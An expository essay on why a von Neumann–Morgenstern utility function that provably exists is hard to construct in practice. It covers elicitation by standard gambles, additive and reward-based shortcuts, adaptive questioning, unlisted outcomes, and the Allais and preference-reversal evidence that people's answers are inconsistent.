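# Why a utility function that provably exists can still be hard to construct

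## What the existence theorem says

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a decision so that the numbers represent a person's preferences. When outcomes are uncertain, the person prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use utility functions to describe choice under risk. Engineers use them to specify what a robot or a learning program should achieve, often reversing the sign and calling them cost functions. The machine then searches for the plan with the highest expected utility or the lowest expected cost.

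In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists for anyone whose preferences meet four consistency conditions. Their theorem is the usual justification for having a machine maximise expected utility. But the roboticist Steven LaValle points out in his textbook *Planning Algorithms* (2006, subsection 9.5.1.3, *Constructing a utility function*) that a proof of existence gives no systematic way to construct the function. The designer usually has to work by trial and error and keep checking the preferences. LaValle adds that in the vast majority of applications people write utility and cost functions without any regard to the theory, so they may reach undesirable conclusions. He warns against too much confidence in the quality of an "optimal" decision rule.

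The warning comes from section 9.5, *Decision Theory Under Scrutiny*, in which LaValle questions the foundations of his own chapter on decisions, including where the costs come from and why anyone should optimise their expected value. His remarks about practice are an expert's judgement, as he offers no survey of designers or experiment. Some support for them comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn behaviour from numerical rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the correct reward function for a problem is rarely clear in practice, yet the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, has only four paragraphs on how to design one when no measure of performance is known beforehand.

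### Lotteries, and why average money is not enough

The client is the person or group whose preferences the utility function should encode, and the designer is the person who writes the function. One person may fill both roles.

The client has preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with probability 1 on that outcome. The notation A ≻ B means the client strictly prefers lottery A to lottery B, A ∼ B means the client is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means the client either strictly prefers A or is indifferent.

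LaValle illustrates this with a guessing game. A machine produces the number 1 or 2, the player guesses which, and a correct guess wins that many gold pieces. The outcomes are 0, 1 and 2 pieces, so three probabilities describe any lottery. Almost anyone would prefer (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), since it gives a better chance of each prize, and (1, 0, 0), which guarantees nothing, is the worst lottery. Other comparisons are less obvious, such as one gold piece for certain against an even chance of two or none. Even three outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, and the client needs a preference between every pair of them.

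Ranking lotteries by the average amount of money they pay is a shortcut that can misrepresent people's preferences. LaValle's counterexample offers three choices: 1,000 euros for certain; a fair coin toss for 2,000 euros or nothing; or a gamble that pays 3,000 euros with probability 2/3 and costs the player 3,000 euros with probability 1/3. Few people would call the three equivalent, although each averages 1,000 euros (for the last, 2/3 × 3,000 − 1/3 × 3,000 = 1,000).

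A utility function can distinguish between them. Suppose a client starts with 3,000 euros, so that losing the riskiest gamble leaves nothing. The table compares the average payment with two possible utility functions for this client: the square root of final wealth, which flattens out as wealth grows, and the square of final wealth, which gets steeper.

| Choice | Average payment (euros) | Expected square root of wealth | Expected square of wealth (millions) |
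|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for certain | 1,000 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Coin toss for 2,000 or nothing | 1,000 | 62.7 | 17 |
| Win 3,000 (2/3) or pay 3,000 (1/3) | 1,000 | 51.6 | 24 |

A client with the square-root function prefers the certain money to the gamble that could leave them with nothing, while a client with the squared function prefers the gamble. Both prefer more money to less. So a designer who knows only how a client ranks the certain outcomes doesn't yet know how the client ranks the lotteries, which are what a machine has to choose between.

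Averaging money makes sense over many small independent bets, because the total tends to settle near its average. LaValle imagines a television contestant who can keep 10,000 dollars or toss a coin for 25,000. The toss is worth 12,500 on average, but many people would find the risk of going home with nothing intolerable. Now suppose the contestant chooses between 100 dollars and a coin toss for 250, and plays a hundred times. Forty-one wins are enough to beat the safe total of 10,000, and the chance of at least that many is about 97 per cent. This reasoning doesn't apply to a client who faces one large bet, so the case for averaging *utility* rests on the axioms rather than on repetition.

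### The four axioms

Completeness requires that for any two lotteries A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. LaValle (2020), in *9.5.1.2 Axioms of rationality*, summarizes it as "You must be able to make up your mind." Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries satisfies the condition, but someone who can't compare them violates it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, stress that someone may be equally happy with an apple or a banana, but people who find justice and mercy impossible to compare aren't indifferent between them.

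Transitivity rules out circles. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Together these two conditions put all lotteries in a single order, from worst to best, but an order alone does not supply numbers that can be averaged. Getting those numbers depends mostly on independence, which requires that A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Here pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling and colleagues explain the condition with two coins that have the same probability of heads. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. A client who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the probability of heads, because the chocolate is the same either way. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes independence as a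 cancellation law, under which whatever two lotteries have in common drops out of the comparison.

Under the continuity axiom, if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some probability p. In other words, a gamble between something better and something worse has a break-even point, where the client is indifferent between the gamble and getting the middle option for certain. The standard gamble, the classic method of measuring utility, searches for this point. LaValle uses a slightly different form of the axiom, with strict preferences, and sums it up as "There is no heaven or hell." If C were infinitely bad, the client would reject any gamble with a chance of it, however small, so there would be no break-even point. Some axiom systems allow infinite values, but the standard theorem does not.

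The client must meet these conditions, and real people do not always do so. LaValle concedes that transitivity is undesirable for some reasonable problems.

### The theorem and what it leaves free

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can now be stated exactly. A client's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries A and B,

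A ≻ B exactly when E_A[u] > E_B[u].

Here E_A[u] is the expected utility of A, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability under A. The mathematics isn't in dispute. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) formalises it for a proof archive in which a computer checks each step.

With a utility function, a few numbers can determine preferences among infinitely many lotteries. In the guessing game, if no gold has utility 0 and two pieces have utility 1, only the utility of one piece is left to find. Suppose it is 0.6. Then the client prefers one certain piece to an even chance of two or none, because the even chance has an expected utility of only 0.5. The same number settles every other comparison between lotteries over these outcomes.

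However, the theorem takes the probabilities as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated them as objective chances, whereas many later theorists interpret them as degrees of belief. On either interpretation, a planner with the right utilities can still choose badly if its probabilities are wrong.

Setting the two ends of the scale at 0 and 1 was a free choice, and it is the only free choice there is. If u represents the client's preferences, then so does v = a + bu for any number a and any positive b, and nothing else does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Bowling and colleagues prove it by taking any outcome x and finding the probability c at which the client is indifferent between x and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability c and the worst otherwise. Every function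 that represents these preferences must place x at the same fraction of the distance from worst to best:

c = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

Only the values at the two ends can be chosen freely. The square root and the square of wealth are not related by a change of scale and zero point, which is why they ranked the three gambles in opposite orders. Because the scale is arbitrary, two clients' utilities also have no common unit. If the client is a group, a designer who wants to add up its members' utilities needs a further rule for comparing their scales.

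A cost function is a utility function multiplied by −1. Minimising expected cost and maximising expected utility select the same option, so the theorem also applies to costs. LaValle justifies minimising expected cost on the assumption that the designer has built the utility function correctly, so that it preserves the client's preferences.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

The theorem can be applied to an agent that makes a long series of decisions, such as a robot or a game-playing program. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. It may pick a single action or give each action a probability. One run of the agent produces a trajectory, which is the full sequence of states and actions. Since chance affects the run, a policy leads to a probability distribution over trajectories, so a policy is a lottery whose outcomes are trajectories. If the client's preferences over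 such lotteries meet the axioms, then by the theorem some function G gives each trajectory a utility, and the client prefers whichever policy has the higher expected G.

Reinforcement learning usually builds G from the rewards at each step. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step based on the current state, the action and the next state. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. If the designer uses a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, each reward is multiplied by that factor once for every step of delay. Knox and colleagues equate the return in reinforcement learning with utility in utility theory and with cost times −1 in motion planning and control theory.

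The four axioms do not settle whether a sum of step-by-step rewards can express the client's preferences. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and the client wants it to turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. A utility function that assigns 1 to the two good trajectories and 0 to the two bad ones is consistent, but it cannot be written as a sum of fixed rewards for each turn. A right at the second junction would have to earn one point more than a left if the robot had turned left at the first, and one point less if it had turned right. Bowling and colleagues discuss the abstract version of this case, from earlier work by Abel and colleagues. One remedy is to include the first turn in the state, so that the reward for the second can depend on it.

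If a reward may depend on the entire history, the four axioms are enough, since the reward for a step can be the change in utility that the step brings. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward that depends only on the latest step needs exactly one more axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, putting the same step before two different continuations may weaken the client's preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step, but it may never reverse the preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from a weaker assumption, that past steps don't affect how the client ranks continuations, and get a more general form in which each step adds a reward and also multiplies the rewards that follow. When a reward function captures the client's preferences, a trajectory's return equals its utility, apart from the choice of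 scale and zero.

### What "exists" does not settle

Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Suppose its operator is the client. Saying that "a utility function exists" for this operator could mean several things.

The theorem guarantees a utility function only when the operator's preferences meet the axioms. An operator violates the completeness axiom if they can't say whether saving two minutes is worth a one-in-a-million chance of a collision and aren't indifferent either. There may be no utility function to find for that operator.

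Even when an operator's preferences are perfectly consistent, the designer still has to get them into a program. LaValle says there is no systematic way to do this, which is an overstatement if read strictly. Continuity guarantees a break-even gamble for every outcome, which lets the designer measure utilities, and Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs a reward function from any preference relation that satisfies their five axioms. Both procedures assume that the operator can answer any question the designer asks about gambles. Whether they are systematic in practice depends on how many questions a real problem takes and how well real operators can answer them.

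Because the theorem is an "if and only if" statement, any function the designer writes down, however carelessly, ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies all four axioms. It is the correct utility function for some imaginary operator, perhaps one who cares about punctuality but not about pedestrians. So nobody can find the mistake by testing the function for consistency, and the designer has to compare it with what the actual operator prefers.

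The optimiser finds the best policy for whatever function it receives, without making that comparison. Even a flawless optimiser will do this for the wrong function, which is why LaValle is cautious about "optimal" decision rules. He adds that worst-case analysis, which judges each option by its worst possible result instead of its average, would have avoided most of these problems, though it has other weaknesses.

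## How to build a utility function from questions, and how many questions it takes

The theorem's proof builds the utility function it proves to exist, which contradicts LaValle's remark that there is no systematic method for doing so. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* builds the function for four outcomes and notes that proofs of the theorem work the same way. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a standard gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

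The same utilities also work for lotteries. By independence, the client doesn't mind if the designer replaces each outcome in a lottery with a gamble the client finds equally good. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the total chance of the best one is the lottery's expected utility. The client prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces the client's own ranking. The designer can therefore build the utility function with one series of standard gambles for each outcome.

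### Five outcomes and 21 answers

Suppose a trip to the airport in the autonomous taxi can end in only five ways: the passenger arrives on time, arrives ten minutes late, arrives on time in a taxi with a damaged wheel, arrives thirty minutes late, or misses the flight. The designer needs at most six simple comparisons to learn that the operator considers the on-time arrival best and the missed flight worst.

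To measure the ten-minute delay, the designer asks whether the operator would rather have that delay for certain or a gamble between an on-time arrival and a missed flight. The designer always sets the probability of an on-time arrival at the midpoint of the remaining range, so each answer rules out half of that range. If the operator's true break-even probability is 0.83, the operator answers as follows.

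| Question | Chance of arriving on time in the gamble | Operator prefers | Utility of the delay lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | the delay | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | the delay | 0.75 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | the gamble | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.813 | the delay | 0.813 and 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.844 | the gamble | 0.813 and 0.844 |
| 6 | 0.828 | the delay | 0.828 and 0.844 |
| 7 | 0.836 | the gamble | 0.828 and 0.836 |

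Seven answers narrow the range for one outcome's utility to a width of 1/128, so the three middle outcomes take 21 answers. Suppose the damaged wheel has a utility of about 0.6 and the thirty-minute delay about 0.4. The designer can now rank options that the questions didn't cover. For example, a shortcut that arrives on time four times out of five and thirty minutes late otherwise has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, which is higher than the utility of a certain ten-minute delay, so the operator should prefer the shortcut.

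The remaining imprecision matters little here. If the designer uses the midpoint of each final range, every utility is within 1/256 of its true value, and so is any average of utilities. The option that looks best can therefore be worse than the best one by at most 1/128 of the difference in utility between a missed flight and an on-time arrival.

Seven answers per outcome are too few when one outcome is far worse than the rest. If the list includes a fatal collision, and the operator would accept any of the other outcomes rather than run a 1 in 128 risk of a death, the operator turns down every gamble in the series. All the milder outcomes then fall between 127/128 and 1, and the designer can't tell them apart. Twenty answers per outcome would narrow the range to less than a millionth. The designer can ask fewer questions by keeping the original scale for everyday outcomes and using a single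 series of twenty questions to place the missed flight between the collision and the on-time arrival, which takes 41 answers instead of 80. The arithmetic stays easy, but the operator now has to judge one-in-a-million risks of a death, and people often answer questions about gambles inconsistently.

### Ten attributes

Most applications have far more than five outcomes, because an outcome combines several features. A designer might describe each taxi trip by its delay, energy use, smoothness and seven other attributes, and distinguish five levels of each. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible outcomes. Two of them mark the ends of the scale and each of the others takes seven answers, so the recipe needs 68,359,361 answers. An operator who gave one every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than 21 years. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) similarly notes that a designer who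 starts from scratch with n yes-or-no variables has to assign 2ⁿ values.

The usual escape is to assume that the utility function is a weighted sum:

u(x₁, …, x₁₀) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + k₁₀u₁₀(x₁₀).

Here each uᵢ scores one attribute, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and the positive weights kᵢ add up to 1. Each of the ten attributes has three levels between its worst and best, so there are 30 scores to find. There are also nine weights to find, since they determine the tenth. The function therefore depends on 39 numbers. At seven answers per number, the operator has to give 273 answers, which takes about 45 minutes instead of more than 21 years.

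Standard gambles can measure both the scores and the weights. To score a middling delay, the designer holds the other nine attributes fixed and offers a choice between that delay and a gamble between the best and worst delays. To find the weight on delay, the designer describes a trip with the best delay and the worst level of everything else. The formula gives this trip a utility of k₁, so the designer can measure k₁ by offering a choice between this trip and a gamble between the best and worst trips overall.

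The assumption behind the formula has a precise form. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) under the name additive independence. Attributes are additive independent if the client's preference between two lotteries depends only on the probabilities that each lottery gives to the levels of each attribute taken separately. It must not matter which levels occur together. For two attributes, this means that for all levels x and x′ of one and y and y′ of the other,

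½(x, y) + ½(x′, y′) ∼ ½(x, y′) + ½(x′, y).

Each of the four levels has a probability of one half on both sides, and only the pairing differs. A weighted sum therefore gives the two sides the same expected utility, whatever the weights are. So a client has a utility function of this form if and only if they never care about the pairing.

Many clients care which goods they receive together, as well as how likely they are to receive each one. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, mentions a bidder at an auction who wants two goods together and sees no value in either alone. For example, an auctioneer might sell a left shoe and a right shoe separately to a bidder for whom the pair has utility 1 and anything less has utility 0. The bidder prefers an even chance of both shoes or neither to an even chance of only the left or only the right, because a single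 shoe is useless. Each shoe arrives with probability one half in both lotteries, so additive independence would require the bidder to be indifferent between them.

The shoes also show how a designer can miss that the formula is wrong. If the designer measures both weights, each comes out at 0, so their sum is 0 instead of 1. But if the designer measures only the left shoe's weight and finds the other by subtracting it from 1, the weights come out as 0 and 1, and a program with that utility function would pay for a right shoe on its own. Measuring the last weight takes seven more answers and gives the designer a chance to notice the error, though the weights can also add up to 1 when the formula is wrong elsewhere.

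A generalised additive model is a compromise. It is also a sum, but each term can depend on a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. One term could cover the pair of shoes while others cover goods the bidder values separately. With ten attributes of five levels each, each pair that can interact adds 4 × 4 = 16 numbers to the 39 of the plain sum.

| What the designer assumes | Numbers to find | Answers at seven each | Time at ten seconds an answer |
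|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,765,623 | 68,359,361 | more than 21 years |
| Any two attributes can interact, but no three | 759 | 5,313 | about 15 hours |
| Only nine particular pairs interact | 183 | 1,281 | about 3½ hours |
| Weighted sum | 39 | 273 | about 45 minutes |

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* uses a diagram of causes and effects to structure the utility function. In its medical example, the designer starts with the patient's welfare, then asks what the length of the hospital stay is worth given that welfare, and works backwards to earlier causes. The designer values each variable only in combination with its direct effects. For twenty yes-or-no variables, each with at most three direct effects, the designer needs at most 320 values, compared with 1,048,576 for a full table.

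These methods all need fewer questions because the formula or the diagram supplies the remaining answers. The accuracy of those answers depends on an assumption about the client, which the designer usually makes before asking the first question. This weakens the objection to LaValle, because the procedure that the theorem guarantees will work is hopelessly long, and the 45-minute procedure relies on a condition that the theorem doesn't provide.

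### Adding up rewards over time

Designers of learning programs do the same thing with time steps instead of attributes. A robot that makes twenty moves on a grid of 100 cells, with four directions to choose from each time, can follow 4²⁰ sequences of moves from a single starting cell, which is more than a trillion. If the designers assign a reward to each combination of cell and direction, they need only 400 numbers, and the robot adds up the rewards for its moves as it goes.

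A sum of rewards failed at the two junctions, where the first turn reversed the client's preference about the second, but it can also fail without a reversal. Suppose a delivery robot loads a crate of glasses or a crate of books, then takes a smooth path or a bumpy one, and its state doesn't record what it loaded. The client always prefers the smooth path, but the choice of path matters five times as much when the crate holds glasses. One lottery gives an even chance of glasses on the smooth path or books on the bumpy path. Another gives an even chance of glasses on the bumpy path or books on the smooth path. The client prefers the first lottery. But each crate and each path has a probability of one half in both lotteries, so a sum of fixed rewards gives them the same expected total and can't represent this preference.

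This client satisfies the condition that *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* calls memorylessness, because the client prefers the smooth path whatever the robot loaded. But the client violates a stronger condition, additivity, which requires the comparison of two continuations to stay the same when the designer changes what came before, even if each continuation is only one branch of a larger lottery. The paper proves that a plain sum of rewards can represent a client's preferences if and only if they meet the four axioms and additivity. The older results about attributes don't carry over automatically, because attribute levels can be combined freely, while some sequences of steps are impossible, such as leaving a room the robot never entered.

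Bowling and colleagues cover the case of the glasses with a discount that depends on the step. Their extra axiom, temporal γ-indifference, says that for every step t there is a number γ between 0 and 1 such that, for all continuations A and B,

1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ∼ 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A,

where t·A means step t followed by A. When γ is 1, both sides are coin tosses. The client faces the same chance of going through step t either way, and doesn't care whether A or B comes after it. If γ is 1 for every step, the axiom is equivalent to additivity. In the delivery example, loading glasses can have a γ of 1 and loading books a γ of 0.2, which shrinks the importance of whatever follows to a fifth. A discount factor that is the same for every step can't do this, although the designer could get the same effect by adding the crate's contents to the state.

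Under this axiom, the utility of a run obeys the rule u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t is the first step and h is the rest of the run. Bowling and colleagues use this rule to construct the reward function from preferences. Their algorithm starts with a collection of very short runs, which contains each possible step taken once and the same step taken twice. It sorts these runs from worst to best, then searches for break-even gambles by repeated halving. If doing nothing has utility zero, the utility of a single step is its reward r(t). The utility of the double step then gives the discount γ(t), since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t). The robot on the grid has about 800 of these short runs, which require up to 7,000 comparisons to sort and about 5,600 answers about gambles.

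Bowling and colleagues call the algorithm efficient, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps. But that running time assumes the preference relation is already available. If a person has to supply each preference, the grid takes about 35 hours at ten seconds an answer. The questions are also odd, because they concern single steps with nothing after them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, repeat a remark by Michael Littman and colleagues that it is hard to put a dollar value on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Similarly, a client may have clear views about whole deliveries without having any view on what one left turn is worth.

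### A task that no reward per step can express

Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward function, one that depends only on the latest step, can express certain tasks. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. The state is just the robot's position.

To see why this fails, suppose the robot may start in any cell and a Markov reward function makes all four directions equally good. A robot that starts in some cell Y then earns the same total whether it goes right or up. Another robot starts one cell to the left of Y and goes right. Once it reaches Y, its future rewards don't depend on where it came from, so it loses nothing by changing direction and going up. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) states the general rule that any policy that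 mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal.

As with the two junctions, the client's preferences are consistent, and the designer can fix the reward function by storing the robot's first direction in the state. This raises the number of states from 100 to 500, because each cell needs five versions, one for each of the four first directions and one for a robot that hasn't moved yet. A designer who doesn't notice the problem has no reason to add these states.

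Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that detect such cases. For one kind of task, the designer fully describes the environment and lists the acceptable policies. The algorithm computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every variant that differs from an acceptable policy by a single action. It then uses linear programming to find rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and strictly better than these variants, or reports that no such rewards exist. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem.

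This answers the claim that reward design can't be systematic, but it requires the designer to know a lot in advance. To list the acceptable policies, the designer must already know how the robot should behave, and people often use an optimiser because they don't know that. The designer also has to know where the robot will operate. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments and still have none that works in all of them.

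To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, they ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The results show that the problem isn't limited to a few hand-picked examples, but a designer can't use these shares to estimate how often it will arise in practice, because random sets of policies don't resemble the jobs people give to robots.

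### Asking only what could change the decision

A designer can also save questions without assuming a formula, by measuring utilities only as precisely as the decision requires. Suppose the taxi has two roads to the airport. The slow road always gets the passenger there ten minutes late. The fast road arrives on time with probability 0.6, and otherwise the passenger misses the flight. The fast road has an expected utility of 0.6, while the slow road's is the utility of a ten-minute delay, which the designer hasn't yet asked about. If the designer treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, that utility averages 0.5, so for now the fast road looks better.

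The designer considers asking whether U is greater than 0.6, which means asking whether the operator prefers the certain delay to a gamble with a 0.6 chance of an on-time arrival. The answer is yes with probability 0.4. In that case U averages 0.8 and the taxi should switch to the slow road. If the answer is no, the taxi stays on the fast road, with its expected utility of 0.6. Before hearing the answer, the designer can therefore expect

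0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68,

compared with 0.6 without the question. The difference of 0.08 is the question's value of information. Asking whether U exceeds 0.5, as the halving method would, is worth slightly less, 0.075. Asking whether U exceeds 0.1 is worth nothing, since the taxi would take the fast road after either answer. And once the designer knows on which side of 0.6 the utility lies, the choice of road is settled. The other answers needed to pin U down to 1/128 would not affect it.

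Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) turned this calculation into a procedure in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. Their program keeps a probability distribution over the client's possible utility functions. It computes the best strategy under that distribution, estimates how much the client would lose on average by following it, and stops if the loss is below a threshold. Otherwise it selects the question with the highest value of information and updates the distribution with the answer. The program needs to consider only a limited number of questions about each outcome, because the most valuable one always uses a probability at which two strategies are equally good, like the 0.6 in the taxi example.

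The starting distribution comes from other people's utility functions. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, estimate it from databases that researchers have already collected, and use the same data to find when a utility function can be split into simpler parts. The method is best suited to decisions that many people face, because a designer building a one-off robot for a single client has no such database.

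Chajewska and colleagues tested their procedure on a medical decision. A pregnant woman chooses whether to have one of two prenatal tests, each of which raises the risk of miscarriage, and then whether to continue the pregnancy. Five attributes describe the outcome, which makes 108 combinations, although more than 30 of them are impossible or very unlikely. The standard recipe would need seven answers for each combination except the best and the worst, or 742 in total. The researchers had utility functions from 51 women. They estimated the distribution from four fifths of the functions, tested the procedure on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had served as the test set.

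With a loose stopping threshold, the program needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. With a strict threshold, it needed between 5.9 and 9.0 on average, and never more than 16. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the average loss from following the program's advice was at most 0.04 under the loose threshold and 0.015 under the strict one. The worst individual losses were 0.28 and 0.087. A threshold on the expected loss limits the average loss, but someone whose preferences are unusual for the population can still get poor advice after three questions.

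The questions also tended to be easy to answer. The first one was on average 0.41 away from the woman's break-even probability, whereas the halving method closes in on that point, where people are least sure. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and used recorded utility functions in place of the women, so it doesn't show how well the program works with a person who hesitates or gives contradictory answers.

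A program that judges questions one at a time can overlook the value of asking several, as Boutilier shows with an example of seven outcomes. Six of them form a ring. The client loves two neighbouring outcomes in the ring, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four, with utilities of at most 0.1. The program has no information about which pair the client loves. It can choose a gamble that gives an even chance of either of two neighbours, or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. At the start, each gamble has an expected utility of 0.35, so the program chooses the safe outcome. If it asks about one outcome in the ring and the client loves it, the other favourite could be on either side, so a gamble on one of those pairs is worth 0.725, still less than 0.75. Learning that the client dislikes the outcome helps even less. Since no single answer would change the decision,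 the program asks no questions.

However, two or three well-chosen questions are enough to identify the pair if the client answers reliably, and the right gamble is worth 0.95. Boutilier deducts 0.02 for each question, which reduces the improvement of 0.2 by at most 0.06. He therefore treats questioning as a planning problem. The client's utility function is the hidden state, each question is an action with a small penalty, and the process ends when the program makes a decision. The program can then ask a question whose only benefit is to make the next one useful. Even for four outcomes, the main planning calculation took more than three hours on Boutilier's computer, though afterwards the program could choose each question in a fraction of a second. He calls the results preliminary and reports that the program sometimes went round in loops or asked nonsensical questions, because it could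 only approximate the best plan.

A designer can combine selective questioning with an assumed formula. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) uses a generalised additive model and replaces full standard gambles with yes-or-no questions about a few attributes at a time. The questions are also chosen by value of information, on the principle that a good decision doesn't require knowing the whole utility function. For a client with a fixed set of options, this comes close to the systematic method that LaValle says is missing.

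The shorter list of questions is enough only for that set of options. After one answer, the taxi's designer knows that a ten-minute delay is worth more than 0.6, which settles the choice between these two roads. If a new motorway opens with a 0.75 chance of arriving on time, the designer has to ask the operator another question. An optimiser that searches through millions of possible plans compares far more options than an interviewer could anticipate, so it needs either a more complete utility function or a client who stays available for questions.

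### Outcomes nobody listed

Each of these methods starts from a list the designer has written. The list contains outcomes for standard gambles, attributes and their levels for a weighted sum, and states for a reward function. Boutilier assumes that the program already has a finite set of outcomes and the probability of each outcome under each decision.

Suppose the taxi can always arrive on time if it stops where it blocks the ambulance bay outside the terminal. The designer's list of outcomes includes delays, a damaged wheel and a missed flight, but not a blocked ambulance bay, so the trip counts as an on-time arrival and gets a utility of 1. The operator would object, but the designer never asked about blocking the bay because they both had an ordinary arrival in mind. Further rounds of halving would measure the utilities of the listed outcomes more precisely without adding the missing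 outcome.

Adaptive questioning doesn't reveal the gap either. The program estimates the client's expected loss by averaging over possible utilities for the outcomes on the list, so the estimate can fall below any threshold even while the ambulance bay is missing. The program also can't assign a high value of information to a question about the bay if it has no way to represent the bay.

Once someone thinks of the ambulance bay, adding it to the utility function takes little work. In a weighted sum, a yes-or-no attribute requires one more weight and seven more answers. The designer can also ask the operator what else might matter on a trip. But that question has no break-even point to search for, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to tell when the list of attributes is complete.

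## When the answers do not fit any utility function

Even with a complete list of outcomes, a designer can recover a utility function only if the client's answers are consistent with one another. Psychologists and economists have tested people's answers for consistency since the 1950s, mostly by asking about gambles, and have often found them inconsistent. The right next step for a designer depends on why the answers are inconsistent, and the experiments leave several explanations open.

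### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The client chooses between options A and B, then separately between C and D. The prizes are in millions of euros.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

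Many people choose A, which guarantees a million. They also choose D, because a 10 per cent chance of winning feels much like an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both choices. Let nothing have utility 0, five million utility 1, and one million an unknown utility m. A client who prefers A to B must have

m > 0.10 + 0.89m, so m > 10/11.

A client who prefers D to C must have

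0.10 > 0.11m, so m < 10/11.

The two options in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so under the independence axiom those tickets shouldn't affect the choice. On the remaining tickets, the two choices are identical.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with much smaller, imaginary sums. In the pair with a certain option, 82 per cent chose it. In the other pair, 83 per cent chose the larger prize, and 61 per cent made both of these choices.

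This matters for measurement because every standard gamble compares a certain outcome with a risky one. A designer who asks only about A and B will conclude that m is above 10/11, while one who asks only about C and D will conclude that it is below 10/11, and neither will see any inconsistency in the answers.

### Preference reversals

A client who makes the Allais choices can still have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, even though no expected utility function reproduces it. Preference reversals cast doubt on whether the client has such a ranking at all.

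Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with nearly equal average payments. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet separately. Someone who prefers the safe bet should also price it higher, but many participants who chose the safe bet did not.

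| Experiment | Participants | Share of choices for the safe bet | After choosing the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | After choosing the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 51% | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 53% | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, bets played for money | 14 | 57% | 56% | 11% |

Selling prices give a cleaner test than buying prices, because buying a bet changes the buyer's wealth, and some utility functions allow a reversal in that case. The participants also weren't indifferent when they chose. In the first experiment they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their preferences for the safe bet averaged about 3.1, whether or not they later reversed them.

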